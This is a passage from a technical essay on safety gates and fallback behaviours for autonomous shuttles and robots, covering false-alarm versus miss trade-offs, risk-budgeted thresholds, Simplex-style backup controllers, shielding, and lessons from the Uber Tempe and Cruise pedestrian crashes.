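The two kinds of error also harm different people. A miss mostly harms someone outside the shuttle, who gets no benefit from the ride and had no say in the threshold. A needless stop can injure passengers or the cyclist behind. It also loses fares for the operator, who usually chooses the numbers behind the threshold. If the operator counts that lost income in s, it raises the threshold and moves risk onto pedestrians. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the injuries and the delays in s separately, then checking whether leaving out the delays changes the choice of gate.

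### What sudden stops have cost

On public roads, false alarms can do more than waste time. Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes suddenly for no reason. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That is fewer than one complaint per thousand cars, but many drivers never complain, so this figure does not measure the rate of false alarms.

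Robotaxis have had the same problem, with worse results. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind. The Chinese news item *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that the riders were injured and that Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking. NHTSA closed the investigation after concluding that a software update had solved the problem. An update that makes a vehicle brake less readily may also raise its miss rate, so the operator has to monitor that rate in service.

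People inside the vehicles also get hurt. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published a review of injury records from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at 24 or more injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving. 凤凰网 attributes 16 of them to a Waymo contractor and up to eight to Zoox, and says the sudden movements caused the injuries without any collision. The contractor, Transdev, reported 11 injuries in 2025 alone, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking.

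These totals do not show how many of the stops were false alarms. If a test car brakes hard for a real child and its driver gets whiplash, that harm belongs in r, the harm left after a justified fallback. Counting such injuries as harm from false alarms would overstate s and set the threshold too high.

The shuttle's engineers cannot take a value of s from these reports, which give totals but not the number of hard stops needed to calculate an injury rate per stop. Workplace records also leave out passengers and people in other vehicles, and test drivers ride with software that is still in development. The operator would need its own data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one needless stop in 100,000 injures anyone, it would need about 300,000 such stops without an injury, which Gate B would take ten months to produce.

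### Choosing a margin that keeps risk within a budget

Because the harms are so hard to price, some researchers set a budget for bad outcomes instead and look for the gate that stays within it while interfering as little as possible. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, work out what the best such gate looks like. They call an outcome a violation if its loss reaches a chosen cutoff, and require that the probability of a violation stay at or below a budget ε. For a situation x, let g₀(x) be the probability of a violation if the system carries on as normal, and g*(x) the lowest probability that any available action achieves. The score is

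Δ(x) = g₀(x) − g*(x)

The best gate falls back only where Δ is above a threshold. Δ measures how much a fallback would help, not how dangerous the situation is. If the shuttle is so close to a child that no action can prevent a collision, Δ is zero and the gate does not brake. This is because the method only counts whether a violation occurs, so hitting someone at 10 km/h is treated the same as hitting them at 36 km/h. Engineers who use the method for driving need a loss that reflects impact speed, or a separate rule that always brakes in such cases.

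In practice engineers have to estimate Δ with a trained model and then choose the threshold from n recorded cases the model has not seen. For each candidate threshold they count the violations V that the combined system would have had, and calculate

(V + 1) / (n + 1)

They pick the highest threshold for which this is no more than ε. For example, with 99,999 labelled objects and a budget of 0.01%, the shuttle's gate could have at most nine violations. The budget applies to all objects, and only 1% of objects in the illustrative fleet are hazards, so if every violation is a missed hazard, a budget of 0.01% allows the shuttle to miss 1% of hazards. An engineer who mistook ε for the miss rate and set it at 1% would allow the shuttle to miss every hazard.

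Joshi and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the average violation rate within the budget if the cases are exchangeable and the fallback never causes a violation. In their example, a classifier falls back to listing every possible label, which is always correct but useless. A shuttle has no equivalent fallback, because a van can hit it even when it is stopped.

They also analyse fallbacks that can cause violations. Lowering the threshold may then increase total violations because each additional stop adds some risk, so the simple proof no longer works. The average violation rate may exceed the budget by an amount proportional to log(n + 1)/(n + 1). The proof of this bound assumes independent cases, a fallback with a violation rate below ε, and a score that is higher where switching helps. The constant in front of the logarithm is unknown, so the proof shows that the excess shrinks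 as the data grows but doesn't give a number to use in a safety case.

The method is also harder to apply to vehicles because it calculates the loss from each possible action using the same recorded outcome. This works for the chest X-rays in one of the experiments, where the patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. But a recording of a shuttle that drove on doesn't show whether the car behind would have hit it if it had stopped. Engineers would have to simulate the fallback, and the guarantee would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

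Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, apply a similar method to damaged robots in simulation. They gave four-legged Go2 robots and humanoid H1 robots weakened joints, extra loads and slippery feet. For each mission, a robot could take a direct route over hazardous ground, a mixed route or a long, easy detour, or decline. A route counted as feasible if the robot's estimated chance of completing it was at least 70%.

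The researchers compared ways of connecting the learned model to the planner. A plain decision policy scored the options by which one an ideal planner would choose, and the robot declined unless the best route outscored declining by a set margin. Outcome models instead predicted each route's chance of success and travel time, and the planner took the fastest route that cleared the margin. With these models, a stricter margin could therefore move the robot to a detour instead of stopping it.

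They used 100 robots to set each margin so that robots would choose an infeasible route on at most 5% of missions on average. Under that limit, the plain policy declined about 32% of missions on the Go2 and 57% on the H1, while the outcome models declined 7–8% and 35–36%. Training the policy with a penalty for infeasible routes reduced the difference, but the best penalty changed with the risk limit. The shuttle's designers could similarly have the model estimate the danger of passing wide or slowing down, as well as of driving straight on. A lower threshold might then cause fewer stops than gates A and B suggest.

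The 5% limit is weaker than it may seem. It covers the choice of route, and a robot can still fall on a route that counts as feasible. It is also a share of all missions, including those the robot declines. If the H1 declines 57% of missions, 5% of all missions could be nearly 12% of those it attempts. Iqbal and Kumar count a declined mission as zero loss, so a robot that never moves would have zero loss overall. This rule is reasonable for a robot standing at the start of a route, which can stay where it is and call for help. For a shuttle already moving at 10 metres per second, falling back carries its own risks, and the loss would have to include them.

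### Persistence rules, hysteresis and delays

With a threshold alone, the vehicle would brake whenever the hazard probability briefly exceeded it, even if a shadow had raised the probability for one frame. This would cause many false alarms. A persistence rule triggers the fallback only after the probability has exceeded the threshold for k updates in a row. If a harmless object's hazard probability had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold at each update, the chance of it doing so at any given three consecutive updates would be 0.1%. The real improvement is smaller, because an object that resembles a child in one frame usually does so in the next.

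The rule also delays the response to real hazards. Suppose that a hazard exceeds the threshold at each update with probability d, independently of the others. The average number of updates until k in a row exceed it is

(1 − dᵏ) / ((1 − d) × dᵏ)

At ten updates a second, the shuttle travels one metre per update, so the same numbers give the distance in metres.

| Chance d that one update exceeds the threshold | Average distance before the fallback, k = 1 | Average distance before the fallback, k = 3 |
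|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 m | 3.7 m |
| 60% | 1.7 m | 9.1 m |
| 30% | 3.3 m | 51 m |

Requiring three high updates in a row adds little delay when the signal is strong. When the signal is weak, a single low update resets the count, and the shuttle may reach the hazard before the requirement is met. Ambiguous objects, which the gate is there to handle, tend to produce weak, unsteady signals.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated crash of this kind in a comparison of safeguards for the same learned driving model. One safeguard, an uncertainty monitor, measures how evenly the model rates its 32 best candidate paths and requests braking when this measure stays above about 0.923 for three consecutive updates. In a scene with a pedestrian in the lane, the measure did not stay above the threshold that long, and the car hit the pedestrian. A safe-distance rule, a planner that predicts where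 other road users will go, and the paper's own system all avoided the collision.

The same monitor also interfered too much. It reduced the car's success rate over 160 simulated routes from 63.8% to 46.3%. Routes on which the car ran out of time counted as failures, so needless braking probably explains much of the drop. Requiring fewer updates might have saved the pedestrian but would have caused more braking. Adjusting the filter could not solve both problems, because the model's uncertainty about which path to take was a poor measure of danger.

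Anything else between the signal and the brakes can also cause a miss. In another scene, with animals crossing the road, the safe-distance rule requested braking. The software would replace the original plan with a safeguard's plan only if the safeguard's plan scored higher, and it didn't. The car braked later but still had a collision. Counting braking requests would have recorded this as a success, so engineers need to measure from when the vehicle slows.

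*AutoAgent0*'s own system completed 83.8% of the routes, using fixed rules to check each path and a vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre when no path passed. However, the simulator paused while it waited for the model's answer. In a separate test on saved scenes, the default model took a median of 4.7 seconds to reply. The shuttle would travel 47 metres in that time, so it would have to start slowing before the answer arrived. *AutoAgent0* also tested a version that could only brake when no path passed. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised successful routes from 74.0% to 83.4% and collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. For every 100 routes, that is about nine more successes and nine or ten more collisions, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would miss the added collisions.

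Hysteresis uses a stricter condition for ending a fallback than for starting one. The uncertainty monitor, for example, withdrew its braking request only after five updates with low uncertainty. This prevents a vehicle from repeatedly braking and accelerating when the signal hovers around the threshold. Hysteresis is also easier to justify than requiring the signal to persist before a fallback starts, because the vehicle has already slowed when the waiting begins, so the main drawback is delay.

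A gate can filter out flicker without resetting its count. Kang and Seo use a running total that falls only a little after a low reading. A gate can also require, say, three high readings out of any five. If the vehicle eases off the accelerator at the first high reading and brakes harder only if the signal persists, a brief false alarm causes little disruption, and the vehicle has some extra room to stop if the hazard is real.

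### The second of delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's driving system did.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and the system classified her as a vehicle |
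| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision with a bicycle and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel, at 63 km/h |

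Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, the system was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

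At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time. If it had braked at that rate immediately, it would have reached Herzberg at roughly 28 km/h instead of 63. That estimate ignores the time brakes need to build up force, and the system's limit on abrupt braking would have removed most of the gain. Together, the filter and the braking limits removed nearly all the benefit a late response could still have had.

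Earlier braking would have needed much less force. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. But the system discarded the object's tracking history each time the classification changed, like a persistence rule that kept resetting its count, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A gate that slowed the car when the labels kept changing might have prevented the collision.

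Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Because the developers already knew about the crash when they revised the software, this is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

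Uber had accepted the delay because it relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. Relying on a human in this way raises the threshold. In the illustrative case, if engineers expect a human to prevent 99% of the harm that the fallback would otherwise prevent, H − r falls from 999 to about 10 and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9%. If the human isn't watching, a 9% threshold is about 90 times too high. In Tempe the driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. A driver who looked down that often but caught every hazard while looking up would still leave H − r at about 340, which justifies a threshold of only 0.3%.

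## Designing a fallback that is safer than continuing

In Tempe, the software predicted the collision only when it was too late to stop. A fallback has to begin while there is still room for it. A vehicle with speed v that takes a time t to react and then brakes at a steady rate a stops in a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

For example, if the shuttle is moving at 10 metres per second, starts to brake after a 0.5-second delay and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, or 17.5 metres in total.

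### Slowing down before the gate trips

Suppose rain cuts the distance at which the shuttle reliably detects a child to 12 metres. At 10 metres per second, the shuttle would brake as designed and still hit the child at about 24 km/h. Setting the stopping distance to 12 metres and solving for v gives a safe speed of 8 metres per second. At that speed, a kilometre takes 125 seconds instead of 100.

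An all-or-nothing gate would keep the shuttle at full speed until the signal crossed the threshold, then stop it. This could well be faster than driving slowly throughout. If the shuttle accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, a full stop and restart adds about 6 seconds plus any waiting, so it would take four brief stops per kilometre to lose as much time. But the gate does not slow the shuttle for a child it has not yet detected, and by the time the gate trips, the shuttle is too close to stop in time. A graded response lowers the speed as the detection distance shrinks, so the shuttle can still stop in time. The traffic behind also has to adjust to a gradual change of speed instead of a sudden one.

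The graded response depends on how accurately detection distance is measured. If the true distance on a wet night is 9 metres, a shuttle travelling at 8 metres per second still hits the child at about 18 km/h.

Human drivers also slow down when something blocks their view. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) simulates a driver approaching a parked bus that may hide a pedestrian. The simulated driver slows on the approach and speeds up again once the view is clear. The model has no explicit rule for this behaviour, which comes from choosing actions that reduce uncertainty as well as make progress. Warehouse robots can also adjust their speed using external sensors. In a forklift system described in NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, fixed cameras watch the loading area, and the robots run at full speed only when no workers are in it.

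### Precautionary safety

Some researchers calculate the safe speed from a risk budget, an approach they call precautionary safety. The budget lists kinds of accident and how often each may happen. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies the approach to pedestrians. The calculation amounts to

allowed chance of impact per encounter = average time between encounters / required average time between impacts

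Suppose that someone steps in front of the vehicle once in 100 hours of town driving, and the budget allows one impact in 10 million hours. The vehicle may then hit the person in at most one encounter in 100,000. On a motorway where this happens once in 10,000 hours, the limit is one in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) Engineers then look for the highest speed at which the vehicle stays within the limit.

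This gives a reason for driving faster on motorways, but the rare person who steps onto one then faces 100 times the risk. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, note that engineers can limit the risk in particular situations as well as across the whole fleet.

The allowed speed also depends on how much evidence there is. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) uses statistical confidence limits for how often perception fails and how often dangerous events occur. With little data the limits are wide, and the vehicle has to drive slowly. As the fleet collects more data, the limits narrow, and the allowed speed can rise if the new data are favourable. A shuttle service could therefore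 open at a low speed and raise it later, which seems easier to defend than starting fast and slowing down after an accident.

Traffic behind the vehicle matters too. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated a jaywalking pedestrian and a vehicle following behind. Gyllenhammar explains in a poster that the follower limits how hard the car may brake, which lowers the highest speed at which it can still protect the pedestrian. Suppose a cyclist is close behind the shuttle, and engineers limit the shuttle's braking to 2 metres per second squared. To stop within the same 17.5 metres, it has to drive at no more than about 7.4 metres per second. So the shuttle should slow down when someone is following closely, even if the road ahead looks clear.

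Much of this is still research. Gyllenhammar and colleagues' 2025 paper lists several open problems, including how to get statistically reliable uncertainties from learned perception, how to cover every relevant kind of accident, and how to calculate the limits fast enough on the vehicle.

### A simple controller that takes over

A vehicle that has room to stop still needs something to decide when to stop and to carry it out. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an architecture called Simplex, in which a simple controller that engineers can analyse fully backs up a complex one that they cannot. It works as follows:

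1. The complex controller, here the learned driving system, proposes a command.
2. A switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe after that command.
3. If so, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller gets control back once the vehicle is well inside the safe region again.

The check relies on a set S of safe states that the vehicle never has to leave. Zheng and colleagues give the condition in their review:

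for every state x in S, there is a control u such that f(x, u) is also in S

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows from x when the vehicle applies u. If the shuttle's simple controller just brakes in its lane, S contains the states in which the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance, assuming the obstacle doesn't move. Engineers then have to prove that the simple controller and the switch work and that the vehicle estimates its state correctly, but they don't have to prove anything about the learned driving system. The state estimate is the difficult part, because the distance to the nearest obstacle usually comes from learned perception.

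Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a system of this kind for end-to-end driving models. Its monitor predicts the movements of the car and everything around it for three seconds and checks for collisions. It enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for errors, up to twice the normal size for other vehicles. The gate takes over when more than a set number of recent checks found a hazard, and hands control back only after a full run of clear checks. The replacement driver plots a path around obstacles and sets its speed with a standard car-following formula:

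acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here, a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. The car accelerates when the road is clear and brakes when the gap becomes too small.

In simulation, the ARGUS monitor prevented about 64% of the violations by three driving models and raised their average driving score by 150%. The average results probably overstate how well it would work on a real vehicle, because on one of the two benchmarks the simulator gave it perfect information about its surroundings. Only on the other did it work from camera images, as it would have to on a real vehicle.

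A fallback can also be a full planner. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), a checking module switches from a neural planner to one that repeatedly calculates the best trajectory from explicit models of safety, traffic rules and social norms. By the paper's own account, the resulting driving is less human-like. Such a planner should cause less disruption than a complete stop, but every added ability makes it harder to analyse, and the Simplex architecture depends on a simple backup.

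### Keeping a safe stop available

Shielding lets a machine take an action only if it can still stop safely afterwards. SARA shield does this for robot arms that work near people. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its control cycle. At each step, the shield takes the next short piece of the planned movement and adds a braking movement that brings the arm to a complete stop. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it stops, and all the space the person's body could reach in the same time. In the simplest version, the shield approves the combined movement only if the two regions never overlap. If they do, the arm continues along the last combined movement the shield approved.

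The proof that this is safe works by induction:

1. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe.
2. Suppose the arm is following an approved movement. That movement ends in a stop and touches nobody on the way.
3. If the shield approves the next movement, the arm follows it, and the assumption in step 2 holds again.
4. If the shield rejects it, the arm carries on with the old movement. All that remains of it is the braking, which the shield has already checked.

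The arm therefore always has a safe stop prepared and never has to find one in an emergency. The proof assumes that the person stays within the predicted region, that the arm follows its commands closely, and that a stationary arm is harmless.

Earlier versions of the shield predicted the person's movement from the worst case in an industrial standard, under which any part of the body can move at 2 metres per second in any direction. This works for a robot arm that stops in a fraction of a second, but it would leave the shuttle unable to drive. If the shuttle checks its plan ten times a second, it would have to allow for 0.1 seconds of driving, 0.5 seconds of delay and 2.5 seconds of braking, during which a pedestrian could move 6.2 metres. Anyone standing within about 6 metres of its path would block it, and most town pavements are closer than that. Even if the shuttle drove at only 5 metres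 per second, the distance would be 3.7 metres. The shuttle's designers therefore have to assume that people usually stay on the pavement, and they have to justify that assumption in the safety case.

Thumm and colleagues replaced worst-case assumptions about a person's movement with a neural network's predictions from camera images, and used conformal prediction to put a sphere around each predicted joint. The resulting regions had less than a seventh of the volume of the worst-case regions, but the guarantee became statistical, with a calculated failure rate discussed in the next section. When a camera input looks unfamiliar, the system substitutes its own earlier prediction, which reduced interruptions by 24% in a real-world trial. Each substitution uses up part of that earlier prediction, so the method can cover only a short gap. It also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout.

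Some designs check the planned trajectories but not the fallback. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one and picks the better of the trajectories that pass a verifier. If neither passes, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, which doesn't need to pass. This is understandable because the vehicle has to do something, but it means the stop hasn't been checked for the situations in which it is used. SARA shield, by contrast, checks the stop before it allows the movement.

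Zheng and colleagues describe a related idea for traffic, called branching. Suppose a car in the next lane might cut in. A reactive planner drives on until it detects the cut-in, then brakes hard. A branching planner starts with an action that suits both possibilities, such as slowing slightly, and commits to one plan only when it is clear what the other car is doing. Zheng and colleagues warn that a planner that switches once it estimates a cut-in is, say, 95% likely still depends on that estimate being calibrated.

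### A second perception path without learning

All these designs depend on knowing where objects are. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second perception path that doesn't use machine learning. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Since this path isn't trained on data, it cannot fail because an object was missing from a training set.

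Two monitors check whether the learned path is reliable. The function monitor compares the objects that several learned models report in a zone around the vehicle, which is larger at higher speeds. If one model's output differs from the majority, the system excludes that model. The anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data, and if it doesn't, the vehicle switches to the lidar path.

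Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test they put a picture of a car on a box in the road. The camera model labelled it a truck, while the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. The test used only two models, so a majority vote could not show which was wrong. In another test a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

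The tests covered each monitor separately but not the switch to the lidar path, which is the main reason for having a monitor. The anomaly monitor is also a neural network, and in these tests it used only the camera. If it wrongly classifies a scene as familiar, the vehicle never switches, however good the lidar path is. A person lying down is also a poor match for a cylinder, so the lidar path would do better to report every solid object in the vehicle's way and leave classification to other parts of the system.

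### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo's validation layer, which checks each proposed trajectory, resembles the switch in Simplex. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the driving model converts sensor data into explicit objects and road features as well as the internal codes that neural networks use. Waymo says the explicit form makes safety checks possible while the vehicle is driving. The model's World Decoder generates the trajectories and also produces signals for validating them.

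If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the trajectory and the check. Waymo does not disclose in the post how heavily the layer relies on them, what makes it reject a trajectory, how often it does so, or what the vehicle does after a rejection. The company reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service and doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

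NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, runs two complete driving systems side by side. It says the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end AI system with a "parallel classical safety stack". A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows the output as either a validated plan from the AI system or a fallback plan, with inputs labelled "anomalies and uncertainty" and "safety guardrails". Chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*, 2026).

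In June 2026 NVIDIA described the guardrails as rule-based functions that operate within defined limits, including automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on the driving model without describing them. None of these accounts explains how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses, or how often it switches. A switch based on low confidence would not trigger for the child labelled as a bin bag, though the rule-based functions might catch the error, depending on how they detect the child.

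Euro NCAP rated the CLA its best performer of 2025 for crash protection and driver assistance. NVIDIA's *Mercedes Benz* classes the system as "Level 2++", which means a human driver still has to supervise it. A safety case for a driverless shuttle could not use the Euro NCAP rating as evidence that the switch works without a human driver. A shuttle operator who buys such a system should ask the supplier for the switching rule and the record of past switches.

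### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi could not stop in time and hit her too, then "followed its programming to pull over" (Autoblog, 2023). According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the car stopped after hitting her, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

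Koopman (2024), a specialist in driverless vehicle safety, analysed the crash using two reports commissioned by Cruise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise's staff knew and what they told regulators, while the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

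The pull-over was itself a fallback, intended to bring the car to a minimal risk condition out of traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape in a busy lane, but in this case the car had already come to a stable stop, and it moved again to reach a better position.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the defect as pulling over instead of staying still "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". According to NHTSA, this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and the recalled software affected 950 vehicles. The description is accurate but focuses on one unusual collision. More generally, the design let a car that had just hit something move again based on its own estimate of what it had hit.

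A safer rule is to stay still after any contact until there is positive evidence that moving will not hurt anyone. For the shuttle, a separate sensor or a person on site could check the space underneath. Under this rule, the shuttle would block the road after some harmless bumps, occasionally with an ambulance behind it. But the delay usually lasts only minutes, while driving off with a person underneath can kill them.

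The aftermath shows how badly a fallback failure can damage a company, especially one that is slow to disclose it. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise later acknowledged that one of the department's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The payment to the pedestrian was more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

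### Stopping in traffic

Staying still has its own dangers. The stopping-distance formula applies equally to the driver behind. Suppose the shuttle stops just past a bend, and a van comes round it at 50 km/h. If the van's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the van needs about 37 metres to stop. If the driver can see only 25 metres ahead, the van hits the shuttle at about 43 km/h. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

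A better fallback on this stretch is to continue at walking pace until traffic behind has enough warning. At 1.4 metres per second the shuttle can stop in about one metre, so the people ahead of it keep nearly all their protection. It needs about nine seconds to cover the extra 12 metres. The van could still arrive in that time, but the shuttle is exposed for much less time than if it waited in the lane for a technician. Engineers can mark places like this on the shuttle's map in advance, since bends, level crossings and ambulance entrances do not move. However, the map does not cover faults that stop many shuttles at once, which can block streets where any one of them could have stopped safely.

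*Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes another Cruise recall, affecting 1,194 vehicles, in which some software versions could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* gives the risk as a rear-end collision with a close follower, so the braking endangered the people who triggered it. A gate that brakes for every nearby road user will make this mistake, because it measures how close the danger is but not whether braking reduces it.

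### Loads and legs

For many robots, an emergency stop means cutting the power. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to rest and leaves the power on. Category 0 is the easiest to trust because it needs no working software, but it is safe only if the machine stays put without power.

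Stopping may not be safe for a robot arm holding a heavy part. Brakes can hold its joints, but a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop the part. Designers can use a gripper that stays closed without power, though it will also keep hold of a trapped hand. Stopping partway through a task can cause problems even when the robot drops nothing. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue, so it needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help. For Kim and colleagues' robot, which held a pan of wax, the safe fallback was to lift the pan rather than stop.

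Cutting power is most obviously unsafe for legged robots. A humanoid that loses power falls over and can hit anyone standing within about its own height. The robot needs power and working balance control to crouch or sit down before shutting off, so a safe stop depends on some of the same joints, sensors and software whose failure might have triggered it. A shield like SARA shield would have to account for the area the robot could fall into as well as the space its limbs sweep through.

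ISO 25785-1 is a planned safety standard for industrial robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. In June 2026 NVIDIA listed itself as an active contributor, which suggests the work was still under way. Without a published standard, a manufacturer has to argue from its own tests that its robot can lower itself to the ground safely, including after the faults most likely to make it stop. Keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall is simpler, but it defeats much of the purpose of building a robot that can work among them.

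### When the fallback has the same blind spot

A perception error can keep the gate from tripping, make the vehicle choose the wrong fallback, or disrupt the fallback while the vehicle carries it out. The Cruise car avoided the first failure, since it braked and stopped, but it then chose the wrong fallback. Preferring fallbacks that need less information can reduce the risk.

| Fallback | What the shuttle has to know | What can happen if it is wrong |
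|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Its own speed and who is close behind | A follower has to brake |
| Stop in the lane | The above, and whether traffic behind can see it | A rear-end collision |
| Pull over | The above, its exact position, and whether anyone is beside or underneath it | It hits or drags someone |
| Drive to a parking place | All of this for the whole route | Any of the above, further away |
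| Ask a remote operator | Whether the link works and the images show the problem | The operator approves a bad manoeuvre |

The gate should then rule out any fallback that depends on information currently in doubt. If the shuttle has lost track of its position, it should not try to pull over. The same rule applies to ARGUS, which treats a car standing still outside a proper stopping place as a hazard and takes over to get it moving. The takeover helps when a driving model has frozen for no reason, but it repeats Cruise's mistake when the model has stopped for something the monitor cannot see.

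SARA shield's prepared stop helps when perception fails suddenly. If mud covers a shuttle's camera, the shuttle can still follow a braking path that it checked a tenth of a second earlier, when the camera was clean. But the prepared stop does not protect against a persistent, confident error. If the network has labelled a crouching child as a bin bag for the past three seconds, every stop prepared in that time relies on the same mistake, and the shuttle may hit the child before it stops.

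A separate lidar path could catch that error, since it detects solid objects however the network classifies them. How much this reduces the overall failure rate depends on how often both paths fail together, which has to be measured. The lidar path also can't distinguish a child from a full bin bag, so it would trip for many of the 99,000 harmless objects the illustrative fleet meets each month. If the shuttle stopped completely each time, the operator would soon want to switch the lidar path off. The false alarms would be much less disruptive if the shuttle slowed to walking pace for any solid object in its way, and stopped if the object was still there at two metres.

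## Testing whether dangerous failures are rare enough

Safety targets for a gate and its fallback can be as low as one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. Engineers can try to show that a system meets the target by driving it for enough hours without a failure. They can also test more common events separately, such as missed detections, and calculate the dangerous failure rate from those.

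### Three million hours without a failure

If a dangerous failure has a probability p of happening in any given hour, the chance of driving n hours without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million hours takes three million hours without a failure, or 12.5 years for an illustrative shuttle fleet that drives 20,000 hours a month. If one failure occurs in that time, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the fleet would have to drive another 1.7 million hours without a second failure to show the same rate.

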